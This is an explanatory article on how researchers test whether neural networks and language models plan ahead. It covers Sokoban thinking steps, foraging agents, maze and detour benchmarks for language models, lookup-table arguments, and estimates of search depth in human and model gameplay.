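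The network has only 1.29 million parameters and no built-in search procedure or separate model for predicting the next board. It learned by trial and error from 900,000 levels, each with four boxes on a ten-by-ten board. It gained 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and lost 0.1 for every move.

To give the network more time, researchers show it the same board several times and ignore the moves it chooses. Taufeeque and colleagues call these repeats *thinking steps*. Six of them at the start of a level raised the solve rate by 4.7 per cent, and more than 16 made it slightly worse. Levels with longer solutions benefited more. In levels that the network solved only with the extra time, it had put its first box on a target about four moves too early when it didn't have that time. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that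 with six thinking steps the network took longer to place the first three boxes but placed the last one sooner.

The network also sometimes takes extra time without being given any. It walks in a loop without touching a box, although every move lowers its score. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these loops on medium-difficulty levels, and most of the loops began within the first five moves. If the network walks in loops to gain time for computation, giving it that time should make the loops disappear. Six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75 per cent of the early loops.

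They also interrupted the network just before it started a loop and gave it as many thinking steps as the loop would have taken. About 82 per cent of loops then disappeared. In at least 60 per cent of levels, the network's moves for at least the next 30 steps matched those it had made after walking the loop. The loops therefore helped mainly by giving the network more time to think.

In another experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues trained new versions of the network with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more often these networks did so during their loops, while the total time they spent in loops stayed about the same. This is further evidence that most loops are not navigational mistakes, though the researchers accept that some probably are.

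### What else could explain the gain

These results show that the DRC's response to a board is not fixed. A network without memory would choose the same move whether it had received the same image once or six times, so the DRC must be continuing some useful computation between moves. But this computation need not be a search through alternative sequences of actions.

The network may simply need time to process the board. Its memory is empty at the start of a level, and the first few steps may fill it with facts such as which squares are dead ends. This would explain why most loops come early. It explains less well why the benefit is larger on levels with long solutions, unless those levels also take longer to process.

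Alternatively, a signal might spread across the board, like the one Martinet and colleagues used to simulate a rat. Each round of computation could carry information about a target a little farther, until it reaches a box and indicates which way to push it. More time would help, especially on long routes, but the network would never have to form two plans and compare them. This might still count as planning, but it would not be lookahead search.

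Pacing could have a similar explanation. Training could have taught the network to delay a push while certain activations are still changing, because hasty pushes often lose the level. This rule would produce loops before irreversible moves whatever the network was computing. The loops show that the network responds to whether it is ready to push, but not that it is comparing possible futures.

Taufeeque and colleagues looked for signs of explicit search and found none. The levels on which the network needed more thinking steps were not those on which A*, the standard search algorithm, had to examine more positions. They also found no values that the network could have used to compare plans. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several complete or partial plans and choose the best. Different levels might be hard for a search that uses other rules of thumb,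 so the mismatch with A* is only weak evidence against search in general.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the DRC on larger boards to see how general its computation is. The network's final decision module works only with ten-by-ten boards, so they replaced it with a simpler one that accepts boards of any size. With the rest of the network unchanged, it solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions. It is therefore very unlikely to rely on a memorised table of boards, but the low success rate shows that its method does not extend reliably. On simple zigzag levels, it solved every board up to 15 squares wide and failed on all larger ones, however much computing time it had.

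### Looking for plans in a foraging agent

Players who don't think ahead do badly at Sokoban, so training on it strongly encourages a network to plan. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, looked for planning in a more open-ended setting, where an agent can survive in many ways. Their environment, ForageWorld, is a grid of 96 by 96 squares, and the agent sees only the 9 by 11 area around it. Food is scattered in patches that the agent depletes by eating, predators sometimes chase it, and it also has to drink and sleep. When it dies, it starts again in a new arena. It earns reward for keeping its health, food, water and energy above half, and receives no bonus for exploring.

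The agent was a recurrent network with 512 units, trained with PPO and without a world model. In the main experiments it also had to estimate its own position relative to where it started. After training, it explored each new arena in loops from the start, each in a new direction. It then moved more directly between patches it had already found. A network without memory did much worse, so the agent was not just reacting to what it could see.

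Simmons-Edler and colleagues looked at the agent 50 steps before each meal and used a regression to estimate how each patch's history affected which one it chose. The agent preferred patches that it had visited recently, where it had seen more food, and where its estimates of its own position had been less accurate. It avoided patches where it had met predators. These preferences show that the agent's memory affects where it goes, but an agent could have them by storing a single score for each patch, without working out a route to any of them.

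The main evidence for planning came from the network's activations. Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained a linear decoder on them to estimate the agent's past and future positions relative to its present one. They fitted the decoder on the first three quarters of each episode and tested it on the rest. It was more accurate than a baseline built from the agent's average movement as far as 50 to 100 steps into the past or future. The agent ate about once every 95 steps, so this is roughly the time between meals.

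A decoder can predict an agent's future position fairly well from its present position alone, even if the agent has no plan. For example, an agent near the eastern edge of the arena will probably be farther west in 50 steps. The agent was also asleep, and unable to move, about 26 per cent of the time, which made its position easier to predict. A better baseline would use the agent's position, its recent movement and whether it was asleep. If the network's activations predicted the agent's route better than this baseline, they would be more likely to contain a plan.

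When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed the requirement to estimate position from the training, the decoder no longer predicted the agent's future position better than chance. Training to forage for reward was therefore not enough to make the network represent that position. Without the requirement, the agent foraged worse in large arenas but not in small ones. The researchers did not change the decoded information to see whether the agent would go somewhere else, so the study cannot show that the agent used it to choose a route.

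In a later article with the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) acknowledge that implicit planning is very hard to distinguish from memory or a simple heuristic using behaviour alone. They still describe the decoding as a strong indicator of planning. A detour test could provide better evidence. Experimenters could let the agent learn the way to several patches, wall off its usual route to one of them and show it the wall from a distance. If the agent is planning, its first turn should depend on which patches it can still reach easily, and the decoded future route should change before the agent changes course.

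## Detours and blocked routes for language models

An experimenter can tell a language model in one sentence that a route is closed. Unlike Sutton's agents, the model doesn't have to bump into a wall to discover the block or explore to find another way, so poor exploration can't explain a failure. But the prompt usually contains the whole problem, and the model's training text may have included similar puzzles.

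### Early tests with rooms and mazes

Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, rewrote several human experiments as text and gave them to eight language models. One prompt presents the task with two chains of states as a story about a building where the lobby leads to rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, which holds 10 dollars. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, which holds 50 dollars. In the detour version, the prompt adds a third route, from the lobby through rooms 7 and 8 to room 6, and then closes the usual door to room 6, so the right choice from the lobby becomes room 7.

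GPT-4, the best of the eight overall, scored 0.55 out of 1 on detours of this kind and 0.56 on the matching shortcuts. Guessing among the three rooms off the lobby would be right a third of the time. GPT-4's score fell from 0.99 when the goal was one step away to 0.82 at two steps and 0.55 at three. It did slightly better after rewards moved (0.67) than after connections changed (0.60). In people, the same pattern suggested stored predictions of future states, but a model that reads about the building once can't have built up those predictions by walking through it.

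Larger buildings, with rooms in dense clusters, were much harder. GPT-4 could list which rooms connected to which, but when it had to find the shortest path to a room one cluster away, it failed all 30 attempts at its least random setting and succeeded in no more than ten per cent of attempts at the other settings. It invented doors, went round in loops or took needlessly long routes. Momennejad and colleagues suggest that the small buildings were easier because the prompt spelled out each route, so the model only had to change one step. In the clusters, it had to combine separate connections into a route.

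Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2024), in *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, showed models a walk through an environment, then let them move through it themselves. In one task, the walk followed the shortest route and the model had to repeat it. In another, the walk was indirect and the model had to find a shorter route that it had never seen. Successful attempts score lower if the route is longer than necessary. If the shortest route takes 10 steps and the model takes 20, its success counts as half. Neither task sends the model back the way it came. Arghal and colleagues came closer to a route reversal when they swapped the start and goal for GPT-OSS-20B.

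With a text map of its immediate surroundings, GPT-4o scored 27.5 per cent on repeating the walk and 26.6 per cent on finding the shortcut. With first-person pictures, no model scored above eight per cent on either task. Because GPT-4o did about as badly at repeating the walk, which takes memory but no planning, its low shortcut score is poor evidence that it could not plan. It may have forgotten the walk or lost track of where it was. A third task showed the complete maze at every step, so models did not have to remember a walk. GPT-4o still finished only 21.5 per cent of the text mazes, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished ten per cent.

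### Forced turns in Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks with the design of GPT-2, an early language model, on taxi routes instead of ordinary text. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. One network learned from shortest routes, a second from routes that were shortest after the researchers slightly altered the street lengths, and a third from random walks. The first network gave the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new trips.

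To create detours, Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced the network's next turn with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability. They closed no streets and ensured the destination could still be reached. The network therefore had to continue from a place its own turn would not have led to, which is a different problem from getting around a wall. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid for each probability of replacing a turn.

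| Training routes | No forced turns | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with altered street lengths | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

A rough calculation suggests that a single forced turn usually ruined a route for the first network. Its training routes average about 38 moves. If each move has a one per cent chance of being replaced, a route of that length has a 0.99³⁸, or about 68 per cent, chance of having no forced turns, which is close to the 66 per cent of routes the network completed. Its training data included no cars that had strayed from the shortest route, whereas random walks can go anywhere.

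Vafa and colleagues blamed the failures on incoherent internal maps. The map they reconstructed from the random-walk network's routes had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over one another. But Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate street map in the same network's activations. When they added the activation pattern for one intersection and gave the network a move, the pattern that grew most was the one for the correct next intersection for 76.6 per cent of streets. The correct intersection was among the top five for 93.3 per cent.

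They then repeated the forced turns, at a rate of 75 per cent, until the network had just enough moves left to reach its destination. It made an illegal turn on 25.6 per cent of rides. A forced turn disturbed the network's activations no more than an ordinary one, but a long series of them left the car far from its destination after many moves, which rarely happened in training. The signal for the current intersection then weakened, signals for other intersections interfered with it, and the network sometimes made a turn that would have been legal elsewhere. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the interference made illegal turns less likely. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) supports this account indirectly, reporting that networks on this task improved substantially with more layers, which help a network keep track of its position, but hardly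 at all with wider layers.

A network can therefore fail a detour because it has lost track of its position, even if its internal map is accurate. It can also complete a detour without searching through possible routes, by picking streets that point towards the destination. Beckmann and colleagues found an internal "compass" that encodes the direction of the destination and favours legal turns leading towards it. When they removed it, the network still made legal turns but had great trouble reaching distant destinations. These findings come from the random-walk network, and the networks that could fail after a single forced turn may have done so for another reason.

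### Predicting a route and producing one

*LLM-BabyBench* (Malek, Choukrani and colleagues, 2025) tests separately whether a model can follow a route and whether it can find one. The 2026 version describes a grid in text, with the rules, the agent's position and direction, and the coordinates of every object. Actions include turning left or right and moving forward one square. In the Predict task, the model reads a list of actions and must give the agent's final position and direction. In the Plan task, it must write a list of actions that brings the agent next to a red ball. A program then carries out the whole list, so the model can't correct its plan if the agent hits something.

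The Plan grids range from 8 by 8 squares with four obstacles to 32 by 32 with 180. Malek and colleagues tested seven models on 320 layouts, three times each. The table gives results for the four strongest. Plan lengths come from near-optimal solutions found by a reference program.

| Model | Predict: 26 or more actions | Plan: up to 10 actions | 11–15 | 16–20 | 21–30 | Over 30 | Length at which Plan success falls to half |
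|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 93% | 88.2% | 88.1% | 72.1% | 59.6% | 36.4% | About 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77% | 99.7% | 92.9% | 76.9% | 48.1% | 22.2% | About 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 98.3% | 84.5% | 58.5% | 45.4% | 13.1% | About 23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 61.4% | 19.6% | 17.7% | 8.2% | 6.1% | About 9 |

All four models predicted the result of a long list of actions far more reliably than they produced such a list. Predicting consequences is one part of lookahead search, because an agent that can predict where any list of actions leads could plan by checking lists until it finds one that works. The models could predict consequences to a useful degree but were much worse at proposing lists worth checking. All four came out by early 2026, and laboratories have released stronger models since, so the lengths in the last column are not current limits.

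The two tasks are not perfectly matched, because Malek and colleagues ran them on different levels. Also, when nothing blocks the agent, a model can solve Predict by adding up moves and turns without using the layout. But the strongest models also did well where the layout matters. On levels with nine rooms and unlocked doors, Kimi-K2.5 predicted the final state correctly 97 per cent of the time and Opus 4.6 87 per cent.

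An agent also has more chances to slip in a longer plan. An agent that had no trouble finding routes, but had a 2.7 per cent chance of a slip at each action, would fail about half of plans 25 actions long and about 17 per cent of plans seven actions long. Opus 4.6 solved 99.7 per cent of plans of up to ten actions, so a constant rate of slips cannot explain its results. Kimi-K2.5 failed about 12 per cent of those short plans, and its success fell more gradually as plans grew longer, so occasional slips may explain more of its failures.

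Grid size was not the main problem either. Among the 16-by-16 grids, Sonnet 4.6 solved 97 per cent of the third with the shortest solutions and 38 per cent of the third with the longest. With 120 obstacles, Opus 4.6 solved 48.3 per cent of the 24-by-24 grids but 80 per cent of the 32-by-32 grids, where the obstacles are more spread out.

Malek and colleagues also sorted the layouts by required detour, counted in actions. The table gives the share of plans that succeeded.

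| Required detour | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 actions | 88% | 99% | 96% | 53% |
| 4–8 actions | 69% | 69% | 56% | 10% |
| 9–16 actions | 39% | 17% | 18% | 6% |
| 17 or more actions | 29% | 5% | 5% | 0% |

These groups do not control for route length, as Malek and colleagues acknowledge. A longer detour makes the route longer, so length alone may explain some of the drop. The detour may also have a separate effect, since Opus 4.6 solved 22 per cent of all layouts with solutions of more than 30 actions but only five per cent of those with a required detour of at least 17, even though some of the latter may have had shorter solutions. Separating the two effects would require comparing routes of equal length that need different detours.

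### Corridors with a bend

The two Claude models write out their working before they answer, which shows how they looked for a route. In one successful response on a 32-by-32 grid, the agent starts at column 4, row 4. The model works out that the agent has to go 11 squares east and 14 south, and proposes going east along row 4 to column 15, then south. It checks the list of objects and finds that row 4 is clear but a ball blocks column 15 at row 9. It then tries going south down column 12 instead, finds no objects there and settles on that column.

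The new route must run a short way east again at the bottom to get back to column 15. This adds a bend but no squares, because every step still leads towards the ball. When this procedure succeeds, the route is therefore close to the shortest possible, which fits the finding that successful plans were near-optimal on grids of every size. For Opus 4.6, the reference program's solution was 93 to 97 per cent as long as the model's own.

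Malek and colleagues see these steady figures as a sign that the models do not search as a standard algorithm would. They expected an agent searching on a fixed budget to keep reaching the goal as the grids grew, but by longer and longer routes. But breadth-first search, which examines all routes of one length before any longer ones, finds a shortest route or, if it runs out of time, none at all. Near-optimal successes alongside a growing number of failures therefore don't rule out search, and the Claude models' written working is better evidence of what they did.

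In a failed response on a grid of the same size, the model checks row 14 and finds an obstacle at column 13. It then tries row 13, which is blocked at column 24, and row 15, where it finds five obstacles. It goes back to row 14, tries to go around the first obstacle and finds a ball in the way. It then commits to a route without checking the rest of it. The model has no list of the squares it has reached or the corridors it has ruled out, so it can't return to the most promising place and continue from there.

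More checking did not correct such responses. On the largest grids, Opus 4.6 used the word "block" 7.9 times on average when it failed and 2.5 times when it succeeded. Malek and colleagues predict that giving the model a record of the routes it has ruled out would help more than telling it to check carefully, but they have not tested this. Their evidence is also modest, since they read one response in full and checked it against others with a language model's help, and counting words is a crude measure of checking.

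A single missed obstacle can also spoil an otherwise sensible plan. In one layout that the reference program solved in 20 actions, Kimi-K2.5 wrote a plan of 23. The first 12 actions worked, but the next nine drove the agent into the same grey ball, although the prompt gave the ball's coordinates. The agent ended up eight squares from its target. If the test had let the model respond after each move, it would have learned of the ball at the first collision. The Plan score therefore penalises a model for oversights it might easily correct along the way, which makes the test stricter than those on rats and mice.

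In a third task, Decompose, the models made a similar omission with closed doors. The model must break a mission into subgoals, such as opening a door or picking up a key, which the reference program then carries out. Given a mission that mentioned a red door, GPT-5.4 included a step to open that door but none for the other closed doors on the way, and the program had to add three more openings. On missions that needed ten or more subgoals, the seven models together supplied only 23 per cent of the necessary door openings, compared with 57 per cent of the necessary pick-ups. A model that had traced the route square by square would have come to those doors, so it seems that the models often listed what the mission asked for without working out how to get there.

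### Search in the written text

The Claude models were planning, by the definition used for the other agents, when they wrote out their corridors. They formed a sequence of moves, predicted where it would hit something and used that prediction to choose a route. This was also a narrow form of lookahead search, since they followed each corridor square by square and moved on to another when it failed. But they searched in written reasoning, which can let models plan much further ahead than they can internally, as the tests on star-shaped graphs showed.

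*SpatialBench* (2026) tested several small and mid-sized models on maze problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed completely without written reasoning and scored 78 per cent with it. The format of the maze also mattered. On five-by-five mazes, Gemini 2.5 Flash with written reasoning scored 86 per cent when it received the maze as a sequence of tokens and 34 per cent when it received a visual grid. A low score on one format may therefore reflect trouble reading the maze.

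What the model writes matters as much as whether it writes anything. In *How Language Models Extrapolate Outside the Training Data*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained language models on grids of up to 10 by 10 squares, each with only one valid route, and tested them on grids of up to 20 by 20. Some models learned to give the route directly. Others first wrote the correct route backwards from the goal, a simple form of written reasoning. Neither kind could handle grids larger than those in training when they had to give the whole route at once.

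A third kind of model learned to write out a search. It listed the possible moves from each square and where each would lead, including dead ends, until it reached the goal, and then traced the route back. These models solved many of the larger grids, but they succeeded less often as the grids became more complex. Kim and colleagues could not get the same behaviour through prompting alone. Their results fit the explanation for the failed Claude responses, which lacked an orderly record of what the model had tried. However, these models learned to keep such a record through training and were not given it as an aid.

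Even a long written search may be incomplete. In the published part of the successful Claude response, the model jumps from column 15 to column 12 without explaining why it skipped the two between them. It may have picked column 12 at random, or its activations may already have contained information about which columns were clear. An experimenter could test how much the model relies on its text by changing one line, for example to say that a clear column contains a ball. If the model then avoids that column, it is using the text to choose its route, but if it goes there anyway, something else determined the route.

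Other models returned hardly any text to examine. Kimi-K2.5 gave little beyond its answer, although it spent an average of four to five minutes on each Plan problem. The Claude models took between 12 and 25 seconds, and GPT-5.4 took between four and eight. Malek and colleagues left every model's reasoning at its default setting, and the defaults evidently differed greatly. The planning lengths of 30 actions for Kimi-K2.5 and nine for GPT-5.4 therefore come from a model that reasoned for minutes and one that answered within seconds, so they are not evidence of which plans better given equal time, or of how well either plans without written reasoning.

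A model's reasoning time does not show the effect of reasoning either. On the largest grids, Kimi-K2.5 took an average of 391 seconds when it failed and 272 when it succeeded, but harder layouts probably caused both the failures and the longer times. To measure the effect, an experimenter would have to test the same model on the same layouts with written reasoning turned off, at its default length, and extended. Malek and colleagues leave the test with extended reasoning to future work.

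Results on other tasks give some evidence that extra computation helps. In *Planning with the Views*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models that accept images, using three-dimensional scans of real rooms. In two multiple-choice tasks, the model had to predict the view after a series of camera movements, or pick the movements that connected two views. In a third, it saw a picture taken somewhere in the room and had to move the camera and work out where the picture was taken. GPT-5.4 Pro, which many people believe is GPT-5.4 with more computation per answer, beat GPT-5.4 on all three tasks, scoring 19.9 per cent to 16.6 per cent on the third.

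The best score on the third task was 21.3 per cent, by Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the best score for predicting a view was 53.2 per cent. The format exaggerates this apparent gap between Predict and Plan, since random answers scored 23.3 per cent at predicting views and less than one per cent at finding the camera's position. The successful searches are more informative than the scores. More than 90 per cent of them ended only after the target had come into view, so the models usually found it by moving around until they could see it, with little sign that they had worked out its position beforehand.

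Wang and colleagues let Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, explore the rooms and joined the views from its attempts, including the failed ones, into a graph. They trained the model on routes through this graph and repeated the process as it improved. Its success rate at finding the camera's position rose from 2.5 to 47.8 per cent, more than twice that of any of the larger models. The larger models' low scores therefore don't show that networks of this kind can't learn the task. However, the small model may not have learned to search, because training on so many routes could also have taught it a direct rule from views to camera movements.

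## How far behaviour alone can separate search from simpler rules

Suppose a language model makes the right first move in 100 blocked mazes. A table with 100 entries, one move for each maze, would produce the same moves, and a longer table could do the same for any longer test. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used a table of this kind to argue that behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system is intelligent.

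Block imagined a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite, and programmers with enough time could list every one in which one side's replies make sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. It would reply sensibly to anything, but Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had thought of every reply in advance. *Behaviorism and psychologism* objects that the machine's flaw is in its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. If so, a better behavioural test might expose it.

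The 512-entry table for the ring is a small machine of this kind. McDermott (2013) argues in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that a table might be an intelligent program automatically converted into another form, so we cannot assume it is unintelligent. Planning is easier to judge than intelligence. An agent that only looks up its moves in the ring's table isn't planning, even if someone used a search algorithm to fill in the table.

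### What limits on memory rule out

Block's table would be too large to build. On one rough estimate that Block considers, an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, each chosen from 10¹⁵ meaningful ones, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because it is a counterexample to a definition of intelligence. According to McDermott, Copeland and Proudfoot answered that Turing, who proposed judging machines by their conversation, never meant to define thinking, so a machine that cannot exist does not undermine the test. Similarly, researchers who give an agent a maze want to know what produced that agent's moves, not to define planning, so they can rule out any mechanism too large to fit inside it.

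Taufeeque and colleagues' Sokoban network is too small to hold a complete table of moves. If each of its 1.29 million parameters holds 32 bits and a first move takes two bits to store, it could store first moves for at most 21 million of the roughly 10³⁰ possible ten-by-ten grids. The chance that it has stored the first move for a randomly chosen grid is therefore less than one in 10²².

Random layouts also show how widely an agent's method works. An agent that chooses correctly on 97 per cent of layouts has only about a five per cent chance of getting all of 100 random layouts right. A perfect score on 100 is therefore good evidence that the agent would choose correctly on at least 97 per cent of other layouts of the same kind, but it is not good evidence of how the agent chooses.

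Limits on memory do not rule out short rules. McDermott describes Dowe and Hájek's proposal that a machine should also have to be of reasonable size, so that it must have compressed what it knows about the world. Search meets this requirement, but so does the rule "take the shorter arm unless it is blocked". Block suggested that programmers might find many tricks that save memory without making the machine any smarter. McDermott replies that the argument should not rest on vaguely imagined tricks. For mazes, experimenters can write the tricks as programs and test them.

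Limits on computation can count against search, because a simple rule may give its answer in one step. The argument from limits on memory and training is weaker for large language models, because they have much more memory than the Sokoban network and their training text may include similar puzzles. The whole argument also relies on facts about what is inside the agent. Block made the same point about a proposal to call a machine intelligent only if it avoids an explosion in the amount of search, since anyone who adds such a condition has accepted that behaviour is not enough.

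### A corridor rule and a limited search

An agent following one short rule tries only two routes. It either moves along its row until it is level with the target and then turns, or moves along its column first. If both routes contain an obstacle, it gives up. The Claude models' written working showed a more flexible version of this rule.

Suppose each square between start and target has a 20 per cent chance of being blocked, independently of the others. If the target is three squares east and two north, each corridor has four squares between its ends, and the two corridors share none of them. The chance that at least one is clear is

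1 − (1 − 0.8⁴)² ≈ 0.65

If the target is six squares east and four north, each corridor has nine squares between its ends, and the chance drops to

1 − (1 − 0.8⁹)² ≈ 0.25

The rule's success rate therefore falls from 65 to 25 per cent, although almost every layout on a large grid has some route to the target. When the rule succeeds, its route is still always one of the shortest possible. Real tests can show the same trend. In the grids of Malek and colleagues, a nearly direct route could solve 79 per cent of layouts on the smallest grids and 32 per cent on the largest.

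Breadth-first search, which also returns a shortest route or nothing, produces the same pattern if it can examine only a limited number of squares. With no obstacles, 61 squares lie within five moves of the start and 221 within ten, so a search that stops after 100 squares would find every target five moves away and none ten moves away. If the limit varied between attempts, the success rate would fall more gradually with distance. The search would match the corridor rule if it reached the near target on 65 per cent of attempts and the far one on 25 per cent.

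Experimenters can separate search from the corridor rule by varying the required detour while keeping the shortest route the same length. In one maze, the target is six squares east and four north, and one corridor is clear. The route takes ten moves and requires no detour. In another, the target is only four squares east but behind a wall, and the shortest route goes three squares north, four east and three south. This also takes ten moves, but the required detour is six. The corridor rule always solves the first maze and never solves the second. Breadth-first search does equally well on both if they have the same number of open squares within nine moves of the start, which experimenters can arrange by adding walls away from the route.

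Mazes matched for breadth-first search may not be matched for other algorithms. A* first examines squares that seem to lie on a short route to the target. It can follow a clear corridor almost directly, but if a wall is in the way, it first examines every square it can reach that might belong to a route of fewer than ten moves. With a tight limit on the number of squares examined, A* would do worse on the detour, just as the corridor rule does. To avoid this, experimenters can make the detour a winding passage with no side branches. Failure there can't be explained by too many squares to search, but success is weak evidence of search because the agent can simply follow the passage.

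### Choosing tests on which the rivals disagree

Testing an agent in more mazes helps to separate search from a simpler rule only if the two explanations predict different moves. Suppose a searching agent and a rule-following agent each make the move we expect of them 90 per cent of the time, and the wrong move otherwise. In a maze where we expect the searching agent to go north and the rule-following agent to go east, a move north is nine times as likely from the searching agent. Three such moves in separate mazes favour search by 9³, or 729, to one. If we expect both agents to go north, a move north favours neither explanation, however many times we repeat the test.

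Beating an easy opponent in a board game, like solving an easy maze, is weak evidence of search. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) tested networks whose weights were constructed directly instead of trained. The Connect Four network won more than 99 per cent of its games against an opponent that moved at random, and the Othello network won about 87 per cent. But the two networks lost all 1,600 games against programs that searched only four moves ahead in Connect Four and three in Othello. These losses do not show that the networks have no lookahead, because the networks may look less far ahead than the programs or judge positions badly.

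Experimenters can find informative mazes by writing each rival rule as a program, running it on thousands of layouts and keeping the layouts where it gives the wrong choice. Pereira and colleagues applied the same principle by choosing mazes where the shortest path often led away from the goal. The table shows what this and other design choices can achieve.

| Design choice | What it helps to rule out | What it leaves open |
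|---|---|---|
| Score only the first choice after the change | Relearning over repeated trials | Replay before the test, or a learned rule that takes the new layout as input |
| Let the agent meet the block only locally | Stored values and ordinary successor tables | Replay, or a table rebuilt before the choice |
| Use layouts on which named rules choose wrongly | Those rules | Rules that nobody has written down |
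| Swap start and goal, or rotate the maze, while keeping difficulty the same | A preference for one direction or a practised route | Rules that work in every direction, including the corridor rule |
| Check separately whether the agent perceives the walls and pursues the intended goal | Misreading and a different goal as causes of failure | Poor memory, slips and lack of time |
| Vary the time for thinking | A response that is fixed from the start | A spreading signal, or slow reading of the maze |

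Swapping start and goal keeps the shortest route the same length, but it can change how much an agent has to search. If the start is in a large open room and the goal is at the end of a narrow passage, a search from the start must examine much of the room before it gets far. After the swap, the search begins in the passage and has fewer squares to examine. A drop in success after a swap may therefore come from a harder search instead of the agent preferring one direction. Rotating the maze avoids this problem because it keeps all distances the same, but it can make a text maze harder to read, because neighbouring squares on one line may end up on different lines. The corridor rule passes both tests, since its two corridors contain the same squares in either direction.

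Experimenters can check perception by asking a language model whether particular squares are open, or what a single move would do. They can check whether an agent pursues the intended goal by putting that goal in several places in an empty maze. The agents that ran to the upper right corner instead of the cheese would fail this second check even if they could get around any wall.

Thinking time is more informative if the number of open squares varies while the distance stays the same. A signal that spreads to all neighbouring squares at once needs ten steps to travel ten moves, whether it crosses open ground or follows a passage. A program that examines one square at a time may have to examine up to 221 squares on open ground, but only 11 in a passage. A much longer thinking time on open ground is therefore evidence of a search that examines squares one at a time. McDermott notes that a lookup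 table of conversation replies would need to store the timing of each reply as well as its words to be convincing, because people take longer over harder sums. A table could in principle imitate the delays of a search too, but any rival explanation then has to account for the timing as well as the moves.

### Estimating how far ahead a player looks

Researchers can fit a model of search to all of a player's moves instead of counting right and wrong choices. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) did this for people playing four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a 4-by-9 board, and the first to line up four wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ positions in which play can continue, but its rules are simple enough for researchers to model a player's thinking in detail.

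The model scores a position by counting patterns, such as three in a row, and weighting each kind. It then repeatedly extends the line of play that currently looks best for both sides, and drops moves that look poor. To imitate human mistakes, it also leaves out some patterns and adds random errors to its scores. Van Opheusden and colleagues adjusted the model's settings, including how many positions it examined, to fit each person's moves. They defined planning depth as the length of the best line of play for both sides in the resulting search tree.

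In games between 40 people, the model correctly predicted 40.8 per cent of the moves it had not been fitted to, far more than choosing empty squares at random would. After comparing it with 22 alternatives, the researchers concluded that a good model needed tree search, pattern-based scores and an allowance for overlooked patterns.

They also tracked the eye movements of ten people, fitted the model to each person's moves, and compared the squares the model examined with those the person looked at. The average correlation was 0.54. In the games between 40 people, the size of the model's tree also predicted how long the players took, with an average correlation of 0.35. These results are stronger evidence of search than the moves alone, because a rule that only reproduced people's moves would not predict where they looked.

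In another experiment, each game had a time limit of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. The estimated search depth increased with the limit, as expected if people use extra time to search. But the players did not play better, perhaps because they also overlooked more patterns at the longest limit. Counting wins alone would not have revealed the extra search.

Over five practice sessions, 30 people played better and their estimated search depth increased. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) relates this finding to an old debate about whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead. The two may work together. Stronger players were better at reconstructing the patterns the model uses, and van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that this lets them evaluate positions faster and so search deeper.

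The model fit people's choices best at a search depth of four to six moves, more than the players themselves described. van Opheusden and colleagues caution that people may plan the later moves only loosely. The model also often continues to search after it has settled on a move. A version that stops earlier gives lower depths, and people's moves do not show when they stop searching. Depth increased with practice under a range of stopping rules, so the increase is better established than the exact depth. The researchers also acknowledge that people may use patterns missing from the model, which could in theory make their search look deeper than it is.

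Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, applied a similar method to language models playing the same game. They had access to the full written reasoning of 14 models, most of them from 2025. They used another language model, GPT-5, to turn 9,696 pieces of this reasoning into trees of the moves each model had considered. The deepest line in a tree averaged between 1.0 and 3.5 moves, depending on the model. This is shallower than the estimate for people but not directly comparable with it, because researchers had to infer people's trees from the moves they played.

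Chen and colleagues then tried to predict each choice from its tree. One method used the whole tree, while a short-sighted method scored only the position right after each possible move. The short-sighted method predicted better for every language model compared. On turns where only one method was right, it was the short-sighted one 1,236 times and the whole-tree one 512 times. Models whose trees included more first moves tended to win more games, but deeper trees made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for this.

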